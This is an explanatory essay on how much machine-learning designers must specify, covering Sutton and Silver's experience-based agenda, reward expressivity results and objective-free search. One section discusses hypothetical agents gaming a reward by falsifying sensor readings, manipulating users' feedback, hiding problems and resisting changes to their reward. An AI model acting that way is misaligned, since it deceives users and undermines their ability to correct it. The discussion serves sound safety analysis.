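# Can machine learning start from a blank, general-purpose learner, or must designers specify the task?

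## What designers specify and what is left to learning

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds systems whose performance improves with experience. The *Introduction* to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* contrasts these systems with an ordinary program such as a web shop, which applies the same business logic to every customer until its developers rewrite it. Learning systems need less instruction, but they still need some. In most cases people choose the task, choose a score for training to improve, and supply a large body of data that other people wrote or labelled. Researchers disagree over how much of this a system could do without. The idea at one extreme is a blank learner, a system that starts with no knowledge specific to any task or world and has to learn everything from experience.

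### Basic terms

The learner is the part of a system that changes with experience. In a mail program, it is the spam filter, which sorts messages differently after the user has marked a few as spam. The objective is the quantity that training increases or decreases. For a phone keyboard that suggests the next word, the objective might be the error in its suggestions, which training reduces.

In reinforcement learning, the learner finds out by trial and error which actions bring more reward. Reward is a number the learner receives after acting, and it learns to increase the long-run total. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the *Introduction* to their textbook, contrast this with learning from labelled examples, where a supervisor provides the correct answer for each case. A reinforcement learner receives only the reward. In one of their examples, a mobile robot that collects rubbish has to decide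 whether to enter another room or head back to its charger. The rooms, the rubbish and the charger belong to the robot's environment, meaning everything outside the learner that it senses and acts on. The robot's policy is the rule that turns what it senses into an action, for example "head back when the battery drops below a fifth". The boundary between learner and environment is partly a matter of choice. Sutton and Barto point out that for a component that only monitors the battery, the rest of the robot is part of the environment.

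Pretraining is a first training stage on a large body of data, usually human text, before training on particular tasks. For example, a firm that wants a help-desk chatbot will often start from a model that another company has pretrained on web pages, then train it further on its own customers' questions.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data equally well. Suppose a thermometer shows 10 degrees at nine o'clock, 12 at ten and 14 at eleven. A straight line through these readings gives 16 degrees at noon. A cubic curve can pass through the same three readings and give 4 degrees at noon, and infinitely many other curves fit just as well. If a learner predicts 16, the preference for the straight line came from the learner, not from the readings.

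### Four places of specification

Specification covers anything the designer fixes in advance. *Machine Learning Basics*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning*, gives a standard recipe that covers most of it, in which a learning algorithm combines a model, an optimisation algorithm, a dataset and a cost function. The model is the learner's structure, which determines what it can represent, and the optimisation algorithm is its update rule, which determines how experience changes it. The dataset provides that experience, except in reinforcement learning, where an environment takes its place. The cost function is the objective. Designers also have to choose a test of success for the finished system, which the recipe does not include.

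Structure includes whatever the learner brings with it, such as knowledge from earlier tasks, from design or from evolution, which Sutton and Barto say influences what is easy to learn. In another of their examples, a gazelle calf runs at 20 miles per hour half an hour after it first struggles to its feet. The environment includes what the learner can sense of it. Sutton and Barto assume that some earlier process has already turned the world into a usable signal, and for nearly all of their book they set aside how that signal is made. The learner never responds to the test, but its designers keep the designs that score well and drop the rest, so over several generations of systems the test influences the structure.

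The table below sets out the four decisions for four systems. One is the spam filter Paul Graham described in *A Plan for Spam*. Another is AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which learns by self-play, generating its own experience by playing against itself (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The third is a language model, the smaller version of *Olmo 3* (2025). The last is a simulation of evolution in a "primordial soup" of computer code, in which Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues looked for programs that copy themselves (2024, *Computational Life*).

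| System | Structure and update rule | Data or environment | Objective | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Word statistics; only the 15 most telling words count | One collection of spam, one of good mail | Correct sorting, with a tilt against losing good mail | Share of spam caught, share of good mail lost |
| AlphaZero | Network with board-shaped inputs and outputs and random starting values; tree search | The rules of the game; its own games, no human ones | Final result: −1, 0 or +1 | Matches against the strongest existing programs |
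| Olmo 3 | Network with random starting values; word pieces from an earlier model | About 6 trillion tokens, largely human text | In pretraining, error in predicting the next token | Benchmarks in mathematics, coding and other subjects |
| Primordial soup | A language of ten instructions; programs overwrite one another | 131,072 random programs, in random pairs | None | Signs of self-copying, such as a jump in complexity |

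No system in the table is blank in every column, and any that comes close does so in only one. The soup, for example, has no objective. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues filled it with random 64-byte strings, joined them in random pairs, ran each pair as one program that could rewrite itself, and split the result in two again. Although nothing scored the programs, self-replicators took hold in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds.

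The soup's designers chose its language, and two of the ten instructions copy a byte from one place to another, which is part of what a program needs to copy itself. When the team tried SUBLEQ, a different minimal language, no self-replicators appeared. People can write them in SUBLEQ by hand, but they are much longer than those in the other languages, which may be the reason. This result is only weak evidence that self-replicators would never appear in SUBLEQ, but it suggests that the choice of language determines much of the outcome before any program runs. Designers specified more in Tierra and Avida, two older simulations of self-copying programs. Both began from an "ancestor" that a person had written, and Avida also gave extra running time to programs that performed certain calculations.

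Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's learning *tabula rasa*, Latin for a blank slate. The description fits in that the program learned without human games. It also did without the hand-written evaluation rules, opening books and endgame tables used by the best chess software of its day. But Silver and colleagues also list what the designers supplied. They gave the program the complete rules, which it used to simulate the consequences of moves. They matched the network to the grid of the board, scaled the randomness of its exploration to the usual number of legal moves, and cut off games that ran too long. The network design came from earlier work on Go. It applies the same weights everywhere, which suits Go because the rules are the same at every point of the board. It suits chess less well, since a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting rank.

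A language model has nearly the opposite profile. Its network also starts from random values, but it learns from a vast body of existing text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in pretraining, 150 billion in an intermediate stage, and 45 billion, less than 1% of the total, in the final stages. The model also inherits its predecessor's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens and derives from one of OpenAI's. Here too, the training objective differs from the test. Pretraining reduces the error in predicting the next token, while one of the tests consists of school mathematics problems, on which the base model scored 75.5%.

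In a spam filter, it is easy to see what the designer specifies and what is learned. Graham first tried to list the features of spam by hand. After he switched to a statistical filter, it learned that "ff0000", the web code for bright red, was as good an indicator of spam as any pornographic term. Other decisions stayed with the designer. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham explains that he counts words from good mail double, which makes the filter less likely to discard a real message but lets more spam through. He had to specify this preference because no collection of mail, however large, contains it. Testing a filter requires a similar decision. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) uses several measures, including precision (the share of flagged messages that are spam), recall (the share of spam that the filter flags) and the false positive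 rate (the share of good messages that it flags). A filter that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless, so someone has to decide how to weigh the measures against each other.

### The blank slate and the child machine

The image of the blank slate is much older than computers. Aristotle likened the mind to a writing tablet on which nothing is yet written. In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Locke supposed the mind to be "white paper, void of all characters" and argued that all its materials come from experience. But he thought this blank mind already had abilities. Some ideas come from the senses, and others come when the mind observes its own operations, such as doubting, reasoning and willing. Locke traced those operations to powers "intrinsical and proper to" the mind. In the terms of the table, he removed all prior data but kept much of the structure.

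In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed that programmers imitate a child's mind and then educate it, which seemed quicker than programming an adult's mind directly. Turing doubted that a machine would need more than about a billion binary digits of storage to do well in the imitation game, a test of whether a questioner can tell a machine from a human. At Turing's own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people could write that much in fifty years if they threw nothing away. Turing hoped that the child's mind would be like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

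Turing thought the child machine's little mechanism still had to be the right one, and he did not expect anyone to find a good one at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He thought this should be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that would fix it. Turing left open how much to build in, and mentioned both a machine as simple as possible and one with a complete system of logical inference.

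Turing did not expect reward to be enough. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information conveyed cannot exceed the number given. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before finishing. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in some language as well, after using rewards and punishments to teach the machine to obey them. So even in this early plan for a nearly blank learner, people make decisions in all four places: they search for the structure, provide the education, hand out the rewards and judge the result.

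### Two separate questions

The debate over blank learners mixes two independent questions. The first is whether a learner can start without any assumptions. The no free lunch theorem, a mathematical result about learning without assumptions, addresses this question. The second is whether designers' specifications limit what a system can discover.

Someone might hold, for instance, that AlphaZero was blank in every way that matters, and also that its fixed objective did it no harm. In its favour, Silver and colleagues found that the program came by itself to play all twelve of the most popular human chess openings, though nobody had shown it any and its only objective concerned the results of games. That is a yes on blankness and a no on limits. (Openings that people already knew are admittedly a modest sort of discovery.)

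Designers can specify the tasks and leave the programs that solve them to evolve. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) ran a soup of programs in the machine language of the Z80 microprocessor and added tasks. Before any penalty for running slowly, a program that correctly evaluated a polynomial had a 100% chance of interacting with another program in that round, compared with 30% for one that failed. More interactions gave a program more opportunities to copy itself. Populations that worked in isolation on a single complex polynomial consistently failed to progress, even with credit for partial improvement. Populations succeeded when the researchers spread the programs over 32 niches, each with its own polynomial, and drew the partner in one out of twenty pairings from the whole population. Solutions to easy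 tasks could then serve as stepping stones to hard ones.

The soup was arguably never blank. The Z80 has a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory, and programs came to rely on it. When Cicala and colleagues removed it, a substitute evolved but spread much more slowly. Specification arguably limited discovery too, because the search in this experiment stalled when it relied on one hard, fixed target. The remedy was to specify more, with thirty-two targets that the designers chose.

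There are three positions on these questions. The first is that a learner should acquire everything from its own experience under a single reward, while people supply only general methods. The second is that a system finds more when it pursues no fixed objective, because aiming at a target can draw the search away from the steps that lead to it. This is the "objective paradox", which Cicala and colleagues credit to Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley. Supporters of this position favour open-ended systems, which have no built-in end point and keep producing things that are both new and learnable. The third is that a learner gets far only when it builds on knowledge inherited from evolution, human data or design, and works on tasks that somebody has chosen.

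## The case for learning everything from experience and one reward

Richard Sutton and David Silver are the best-known supporters of learning everything from experience under a single reward. Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta and co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Silver, a former student of Sutton's, led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaZero.

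### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. The price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but a single research project is so short that the amount available seems fixed, and adding human knowledge of the subject is one of the few ways to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, which favours programs that can use it. Hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it less able to do so.

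Sutton gives four cases. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, modern neural networks have replaced programs written to look for edges or simple solid shapes. Sutton says these networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance.

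That last case shows how hard it is to build in nothing. Convolution uses the same weights at every position, as in AlphaZero's network, so an image network starts with the assumption that a cat looks the same anywhere in the picture. Sutton advises building in only "meta-methods" that can find the world's complexity, and he lists symmetries among the things to leave out. Convolution builds in a symmetry, so his winning example in vision still contains some of what he wants to remove, although much less than its rivals did. His evidence is also four prominent successes rather than a survey of the field, and in each of them people had already decided what counted as success.

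Large language models fit the lesson only in part. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview from 2026, Sutton calls them both a positive and a negative example. They scaled enormously with computation, but did so by absorbing human writing, which is finite. He also says he is not against prior knowledge. He thinks it should work together with learning, and that the two became opposed only because people who were fond of existing knowledge neglected learning. Nor does he expect every future robot to learn from scratch, since it will be easy to copy an experienced robot and let the copy continue from there. He wants the design to contain no knowledge about the world, but an individual machine may start with a great deal of it, provided that an earlier machine learned it.

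### Why a simple goal might be enough

The history suggests that designers should supply less, but it doesn't explain why a system given so little would become intelligent. Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, proposed an answer in *Reward is enough* (2021). Researchers usually treat language, perception, planning and social intelligence as separate problems, each with its own objective. The paper's hypothesis is that all these abilities develop to maximise a single reward when the environment is rich enough to require them.

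The main example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger. It has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them on branches and soil, in wind and snow, and choose where to hide them. It also has to remember the hiding places and mislead other squirrels about them. The objective doesn't specify any of these abilities, but each is useful because food is hard to get in that environment. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would likewise need to recognise dirty utensils in heaps and bad light, predict future mess from conversation, and persuade small children to make less of it.

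Silver and colleagues hypothesise that very different rewards would lead to much the same abilities. This goes further than the trivial claim that designers can get almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, for instance by rewarding an agent for each object it names correctly. A squirrel that maximised its survival time, or minimised its pain, would still have to see, move and remember. If they are right, the choice of reward matters little for whether intelligence appears, and designers have little to specify. They add that the approach explains why an ability exists. An animal learns to tell crocodiles from logs because crocodiles eat it, whereas a system can be trained on labelled pictures to make the same distinction without any such reason.

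The argument is strongest as a claim about finished agents, because any agent that does very well in a demanding environment must have the abilities the environment demands. The 2021 paper only conjectures that trial and error would produce such an agent, and allows that a good one may need algorithms nobody has discovered. It also accepts that some knowledge must be present from birth, since a newborn gazelle may have to flee a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. But it argues that such knowledge can only be a small share of what an agent might need, which far exceeds what any agent could carry from birth. An early human, for example, might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, and might have had to face polar bears or lions, and to build with ice or mud.

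The hypothesis also moves much of the specification from the objective to the environment. A squirrel already has a forest to learn in, but a designer who trains an agent in simulation has to supply the environment. A reward for winning at noughts and crosses would never lead to language, because the game doesn't require it.

### Streams of experience and grounded rewards

By 2025 the most capable systems had learned mainly from human text, not from experience and a single reward. Silver and Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that this phase would end. They wrote that a system can become competent in many subjects by imitating people, but that high-quality human data is running out and doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. In their view, further progress needs data that improves as the agent does, which the agent can get from its own interactions with the world.

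They expect the agents of this new period to differ from chatbots, which typically answer a request and carry little over to the next one. An experiential agent would act and observe in a single stream lasting months or years, and could accept a short-term loss for a distant goal. A health assistant, for example, might follow someone's sleep and activity through a wearable device and adjust its advice as trends emerged. Besides producing text, agents would run code, operate telescopes or control laboratory equipment. They would plan with a world model, a learned predictor of what their actions will cause, in whatever internal language works best.

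The largest change is to base rewards on measured consequences instead of what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an answer before anyone has acted on it. Developers commonly train language models on such ratings. Silver and Sutton think this puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent cannot learn a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. A reward that measures consequences is called grounded, and it can still come from a human. For example, an expert who scores a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, but someone who bakes the cake and reports how it tasted is giving a grounded reward. Grounded rewards could also come from exam results, profit, energy consumption or the measured strength of a new material.

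Silver and Sutton use a thought experiment to argue that learning from people limits what an agent can achieve. An agent trained on human thoughts and expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on those from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these ways of thinking by testing them against the world, so an agent that only imitated people would have kept them. The argument is persuasive about imitation but less so about training on human ratings, since people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced, such as a clever proof.

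A single fixed signal would make a poor assistant, because users want different things. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward with two levels:

1. The user states a broad goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network, which serves as the reward function, takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment and turns them into one number. For fitness, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps.
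3. The agent learns by trial and error to increase that number.
4. From time to time the user reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network, which may then give sleep more weight and steps less.

The lower level optimises signals from the world, and the upper level optimises the user's feedback. Silver and Sutton hope this will let a little human data direct a lot of autonomous learning. People would do less work than if they labelled every answer, but they would still help set the objective. For a fitness goal, for example, someone has to connect the heart monitor and decide when the agent's measure of "fitness" matches what the user means.

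### How OaK would work

Neither paper describes the inside of the agent. Sutton's proposal for that is OaK, short for "options and knowledge", which he presented at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in May 2026. A report in the student newspaper The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), records his design goals. He wants a general mind that starts with "nothing specific to the world" and gets its knowledge from experience. It should learn while in use, rather than in a separate training phase beforehand. Its abstractions should be open-ended, meaning that the agent keeps forming new concepts out of old ones without a limit set by the designer.

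Sutton illustrated the third goal with a video of a baby going from toy to toy. The baby seems to set itself small problems, such as how to make a toy repeat its sound. OaK turns this kind of play into a cycle, which the same toy can illustrate:

1. **Feature.** The agent constructs a new signal from those it already has, such as one that switches on when the toy makes its sound.
2. **Subproblem.** If the feature looks useful, the agent sets itself the problem of bringing it about.
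3. **Option.** By trial and error it learns a way of behaving that solves the subproblem, together with a rule for when to stop. Here the option might be to reach, grip and shake until the sound comes.
4. **Transition model.** It learns to predict what will follow if it carries out the option, including where it will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way.
5. **Plan.** It uses these predictions to choose between sequences of options, and so can think in large steps like "fetch the toy, then shake it" instead of in movements of single muscles.

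The agent uses the results to build more features, and the cycle repeats at a higher level. One overall reward still defines success. The agent creates the subproblems itself, and Sutton stressed that designers could not possibly build all of them in.

His reason is what he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents with minds just as complex. Every agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed applied this argument to training in simulators and on synthetic data. Engineers who wanted a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, would first have to work out what practice data it needed, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights could start without that work.

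Parts of the cycle exist already, although Sutton said in the same interview, while allowing that he might be overlooking something, that the field has no system that learns a model and then plans with it. MuZero, a DeepMind program that Silver helped to develop, does both. It became better than people at many games although it started without even the rules, as Fortune (2026) notes. Javed immediately narrowed Sutton's claim to models built on abstractions that the system has discovered for itself. OaK adds this part, which has not been demonstrated.

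The main obstacle is continual learning. When an ordinary neural network trains on one new example at a time, each adjustment can damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Networks that train for a long time can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn anything new. Sutton proposes two remedies. The first gives each connection in the network its own step size, which determines how much a new example can change it. The network learns these step sizes too, so that connections holding settled knowledge barely change. Common training methods such as Adam also vary the step sizes, but Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024) object in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* that these methods use a rule of thumb instead of learning them. The second remedy, continual backprop, keeps adding units with random starting values, because the variety from the network's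 initial random values eventually runs out.

Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" in the interview. He was more guarded at MIT, where The Tech quotes him as saying that the field has needed reliable continual learning for forty years: "I just want to acknowledge we don't have it yet". He gave this as the main reason he could not show any large-scale example of OaK. OaK is therefore still a research plan. It is a reasoned guess about what a learner with nothing specific to the world built in would need, and not yet evidence that such a learner can get far.

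### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Both men now run companies that are trying to build such agents. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Silver's London firm raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first round of venture funding ever in Europe. Four of the six people it added by September had worked with Silver at DeepMind. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by Huang and Lin for Sequoia Capital, one of the investors, says the company wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining.

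Ineffable has not yet shown any of this. The forecasting company FutureSearch looked for papers, benchmarks and demonstrations in 2026 and found none. Its median forecast for a first public result is November 2027, and it thinks the result will most likely involve games or simulated environments.

Sutton and Javed launched Oak Lab in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, the lab aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters (adjustable values) that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Javed admits that present hardware can't do this, since just keeping that many parameters in memory would probably take more than that. He expects it to become feasible in five to ten years.

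Oak Lab's first research post, on a learning algorithm called NetworkIDBD, is much smaller in scale than the lab's goal. Standard training attributes each error to all of a network's parameters, so the network learns noise along with the real pattern. According to The Next Web, NetworkIDBD gives credit only to signals that help with prediction, and in the lab's tests it found the pattern where the standard method failed. The result is relevant to continual learning, the missing component, but not yet to agents. The lab has since attracted investors, including Sequoia Capital. BetaKit dates the announcement to November but could not establish the amount (*Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*, 2026).

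The two companies differ somewhat on pretraining. Ineffable's investors advertise the absence of pretraining. Javed says in the Sequoia Capital interview that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, and that he mainly objects to their stopping the model from learning afterwards. On this view, a learner need not start blank as long as it keeps learning.

### Can one number express any goal?

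All of these plans have the agent maximise a single number. Silver and colleagues point out that such a number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. The reward hypothesis is the more ambitious claim that rewards can represent every goal. David Abel and colleagues tested it in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They proved that Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state of the environment and the action the agent takes there, cannot express some simple tasks.

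For example, suppose a robot works in a house with two rooms, each with a left door and a right door that both lead to the other room. The owner wants the robot to always go in the same direction but does not mind which. The policies "left in both rooms" and "right in both rooms" are therefore acceptable, while the two that mix directions are not.

Suppose that some Markov reward r makes both acceptable policies optimal. Let V(1) and V(2) be the highest long-run totals the robot can get starting from each room, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the discount on later rewards. If "left in both rooms" is optimal, then:

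- r(1, left) + γV(2) = V(1)
- r(2, left) + γV(1) = V(2)

If "right in both rooms" is optimal as well, then:

- r(1, right) + γV(2) = V(1)
- r(2, right) + γV(1) = V(2)

The first equation of the first pair and the second equation of the second pair together describe a robot that goes left in room 1 and right in room 2. They show that this robot also earns V(1) and V(2), so the mixed policy is optimal too. Any Markov reward that allows both of the owner's policies must therefore also allow the ones the owner wanted to rule out.

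A simple repair is to include the direction of the robot's last move in the state and give a reward of 1 for moving in that direction again. The 2021 definition of the problem allows this, because it lets the environment's next signal, including the reward, depend on the whole history. But the designer then has to know in advance which part of the past matters to the goal, and make sure the state records it.

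In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when a goal can be expressed as a Markov reward. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories and gambles over histories. Four of their five conditions come from the standard economic theory of choice under risk. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The fifth concerns time and is easiest to see without discounting. Let t be one step of experience, and A and B two possible futures. The first gamble gives an even chance of "t, then A" or B alone. The second gives an even chance of "t, then B" or A alone. Anyone whose goal is a sum of rewards must be indifferent between these gambles, because t, A and B each appear in both with the same probability.

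Let t be a move to the left, A a long run of moves to the left, and B a long run of moves to the right. The robot's owner prefers the first gamble because it produces a robot that keeps moving in one direction, whatever the outcome. The second has an even chance of producing a robot that goes left once and then right forever. This preference breaks the fifth condition, which requires the owner to be indifferent between the two gambles. If the discount may vary from step to step, a Markov reward can exactly represent preferences if and only if they meet all five conditions.

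Peter Vamplew and colleagues made a different objection in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022), a direct response to the 2021 paper. They want agents to receive a separate reward for each objective, because combining the rewards into one can rule out options that people want. For example, three heating plans might score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for comfort and economy. A householder who dislikes extremes would choose the last, but an agent maximizing a weighted average never would, because that plan averages 4 whatever the weights, and one of the others always averages at least 5. Keeping the objectives separate also helps when priorities change, since an agent that has learned only about the combined reward may have to learn again.

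A defender of single rewards can answer that the number need not be an average. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores would select the third plan, though the designer would have to specify more, as with the robot's repair. Silver and colleagues have a more basic defence, because their hypothesis differs from the reward hypothesis. It requires only that some simple goals call for many abilities, not that there be a reward for every goal anyone might have. The mathematical results do not affect that claim. They matter more for the proposals of 2025, in which users are meant to be able to steer an agent towards whatever they want.

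### Would the agent want what its users want?

An agent may not acquire the intended goal, even if one number can express it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2025 that the two-level scheme would not produce an agent that wants what its users want. Training strengthens whatever raises the reward, whether or not it serves the user's goal. In the fitness example, better health could raise the reward, but so could a heart monitor that gives falsely healthy readings or a user whom the agent has talked into reporting satisfaction. The upper level does not solve this problem, because a capable agent can also influence the user's reports.

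Silver and Sutton anticipated part of this. They accept that long-running autonomous agents carry greater risks and give people fewer chances to intervene, but they answer that the reward can change as experience reveals its flaws. They take the well-known example of an agent told to make paperclips, which might in theory use up all the Earth's resources. Under their scheme, signs of human concern would modify the reward long before that. They say people already manage each other this way, setting goals and revising them when someone games the system. Silver and Sutton add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

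The comparison with people only partly supports Silver and Sutton's case. A manager can revise an employee's targets because the manager usually finds out about the gaming and the employee can't prevent the revision. Users might not be able to detect gaming or change the reward if the agent is more capable than they are, and the agent may earn more under its current reward if nobody changes it. Silver and Sutton also expect an experiential agent to recognise when its behaviour causes distress, and to adapt. Their agents would probably be good at recognising distress, but how an agent responds depends on the goals it has learned, and the same ability would help it keep its users from noticing anything wrong.

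## The case for searching without a fixed objective

Silver and Sutton would let people correct an agent's reward over time, but the agent would still try to increase a number throughout its life. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune doubt that this leads to the most ambitious goals. They accept that a score works well when the goal is close to what a system can already do. But they argue that the discoveries leading to a distant goal, which they call stepping stones, rarely resemble it, so a search that rewards only closeness to the goal discards them.

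Advocates of searching without a fixed objective take natural evolution as their model. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) describes evolution as a single run of a single algorithm that produced all of nature and has kept producing new forms for billions of years. By contrast, an ordinary search for fast walkers would discard a precursor of wings because it doesn't make anything walk faster.

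### Deceptive objectives

A score can fail by giving no information. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) repeats Stanley and Lehman's example of someone trying to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. The tests can't guide selection until something with roughly a child's intelligence exists.

A deceptive score is worse because it steers the search away from the goal. Suppose a robot starts in a maze ten metres west of the exit. A corridor runs straight towards the exit but ends in a wall after eight metres. The only open route goes six metres north, ten metres east and six metres south. The designer tries many robots, keeps those that finish at the shortest straight-line distance from the exit, and makes small random changes to them.

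A robot in the dead end finishes 2 metres from the exit. One that reaches the first corner of the open route finishes 11.7 metres away, further than where it started. A robot on the open route finishes closer to the exit than one in the dead end only after covering 20 of the route's 22 metres. Long before any robot gets that far, selection will have filled the population with robots that drive into the wall.

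The designer could solve this maze with a score that measures the remaining distance along the open route, so that every step in the right direction counts as progress. But this requires a map, and nobody has one for an unsolved problem. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) describes a common workaround, which is to train on a series of graded tasks. A simulated two-legged robot falls over on every early attempt, so a score for walking does not detect improvements in how it swings its legs. Researchers therefore first hung such a robot from a string, but they had to know something about walking to think of doing this.

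Clune thinks that most major technologies had stepping stones that nobody could have predicted. Rewarding engineers for devices that heated food ever faster would not have produced the microwave oven, which came out of radar research. This example is good evidence of unpredictability but weaker evidence against objectives, since the engineers who built radar had a clear objective of their own. It suggests that a society with many objectives will make discoveries that no single objective would have led to. Cicala and colleagues' soup of programs fits this reading, since it succeeded with thirty-two targets after failing with one.

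### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley went further and removed the objective from the search altogether. Their algorithm, novelty search, rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier candidates. It works as follows:

1. Run each candidate and describe its behaviour by a vector, a short list of numbers. For a robot in a maze, the vector can be the coordinates of the place where it stops.
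2. Find the candidate's k nearest neighbours, meaning the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries. The novelty score is the mean distance to them: ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)], where x is the candidate's behaviour and μ₁ to μₖ are its neighbours.
3. If the score exceeds a threshold, add the behaviour to the archive permanently.
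4. Let the candidates with the highest scores reproduce with small random changes, and repeat.

In the maze above, suppose that three earlier robots stopped in the dead end at (8, 0) and one never left the start at (0, 0). Let k be 2 (Lehman and Stanley used 15). A new robot that stops at (7, 0) has two neighbours at a distance of 1 metre, so it scores 1. Another new robot stops at (0, 6), the first corner of the open route. Its nearest neighbours are the robot at the start, 6 metres away, and one in the dead end, 10 metres away, so it scores (6 + 10) / 2 = 8. A score for closeness to the exit would favour the first robot, which is 3 metres from the exit.

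Once (0, 6) is in the archive, stopping there is less novel. Another robot that does so has neighbours at distances of 0 and 6 and scores only 3, while one that continues along the route to (5, 6) scores about 5.9. The search therefore keeps moving into unvisited parts of the maze, one of which contains the exit. In Lehman and Stanley's harder maze, this method found the exit in nearly every run, while selecting robots for closeness to the exit almost always failed.

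Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search does not have to try everything, because a vast number of different neural networks drive a robot to the same spot in a maze, and the algorithm treats them as one behaviour. The number of behaviours in the maze is therefore manageable, even though the number of possible networks is effectively infinite. They also expect behaviours to become more complex, because the simple ones run out first. A program learning draughts against a champion would first lose in every simple way, and would eventually have to play well to do anything new.

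The designer still contributes a good deal. Lehman and Stanley say that the measure of behaviour has to suit the problem, and they recorded where each robot stopped because the task was to reach a place. If they had recorded top speed instead, a robot at the exit would have looked the same as an equally fast one in the dead end. The choice of measure therefore contains a hint about the goal, though a much vaguer one than the distance to the exit. The algorithm also does not improve a solution after finding it, so Lehman and Stanley suggest refining the most promising results with an ordinary objective.

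### AI-generating algorithms

Clune applied this way of thinking to the whole of AI research. Most researchers, Clune wrote in 2019, were on a "manual path". They invented the components of intelligence one at a time, such as convolution, memory or methods of exploration, and assumed that someone would later assemble dozens or hundreds of them into one machine. The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which would find the components and their combination by itself. It has what Clune calls three pillars:

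- **Architectures.** A search program, not an engineer, designs the structure of the neural network.
- **Learning algorithms.** An outer process of training adjusts a network over many lifetimes, so that within each lifetime the network becomes better at learning. Evolution played the part of the outer process for animals, whose brains then learn quickly from little experience.
- **Learning environments.** The system generates its own tasks and worlds, in an order that suits what its agents can already do.

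The first two pillars automate the design of the learner's structure and update rule, and the third automates the design of its environment. Clune considers the third the hardest and least studied. Self-play already gives an agent ever stronger opponents, but the game stays the same, so an agent that only practices Go will never learn to write poetry or invent a flying machine.

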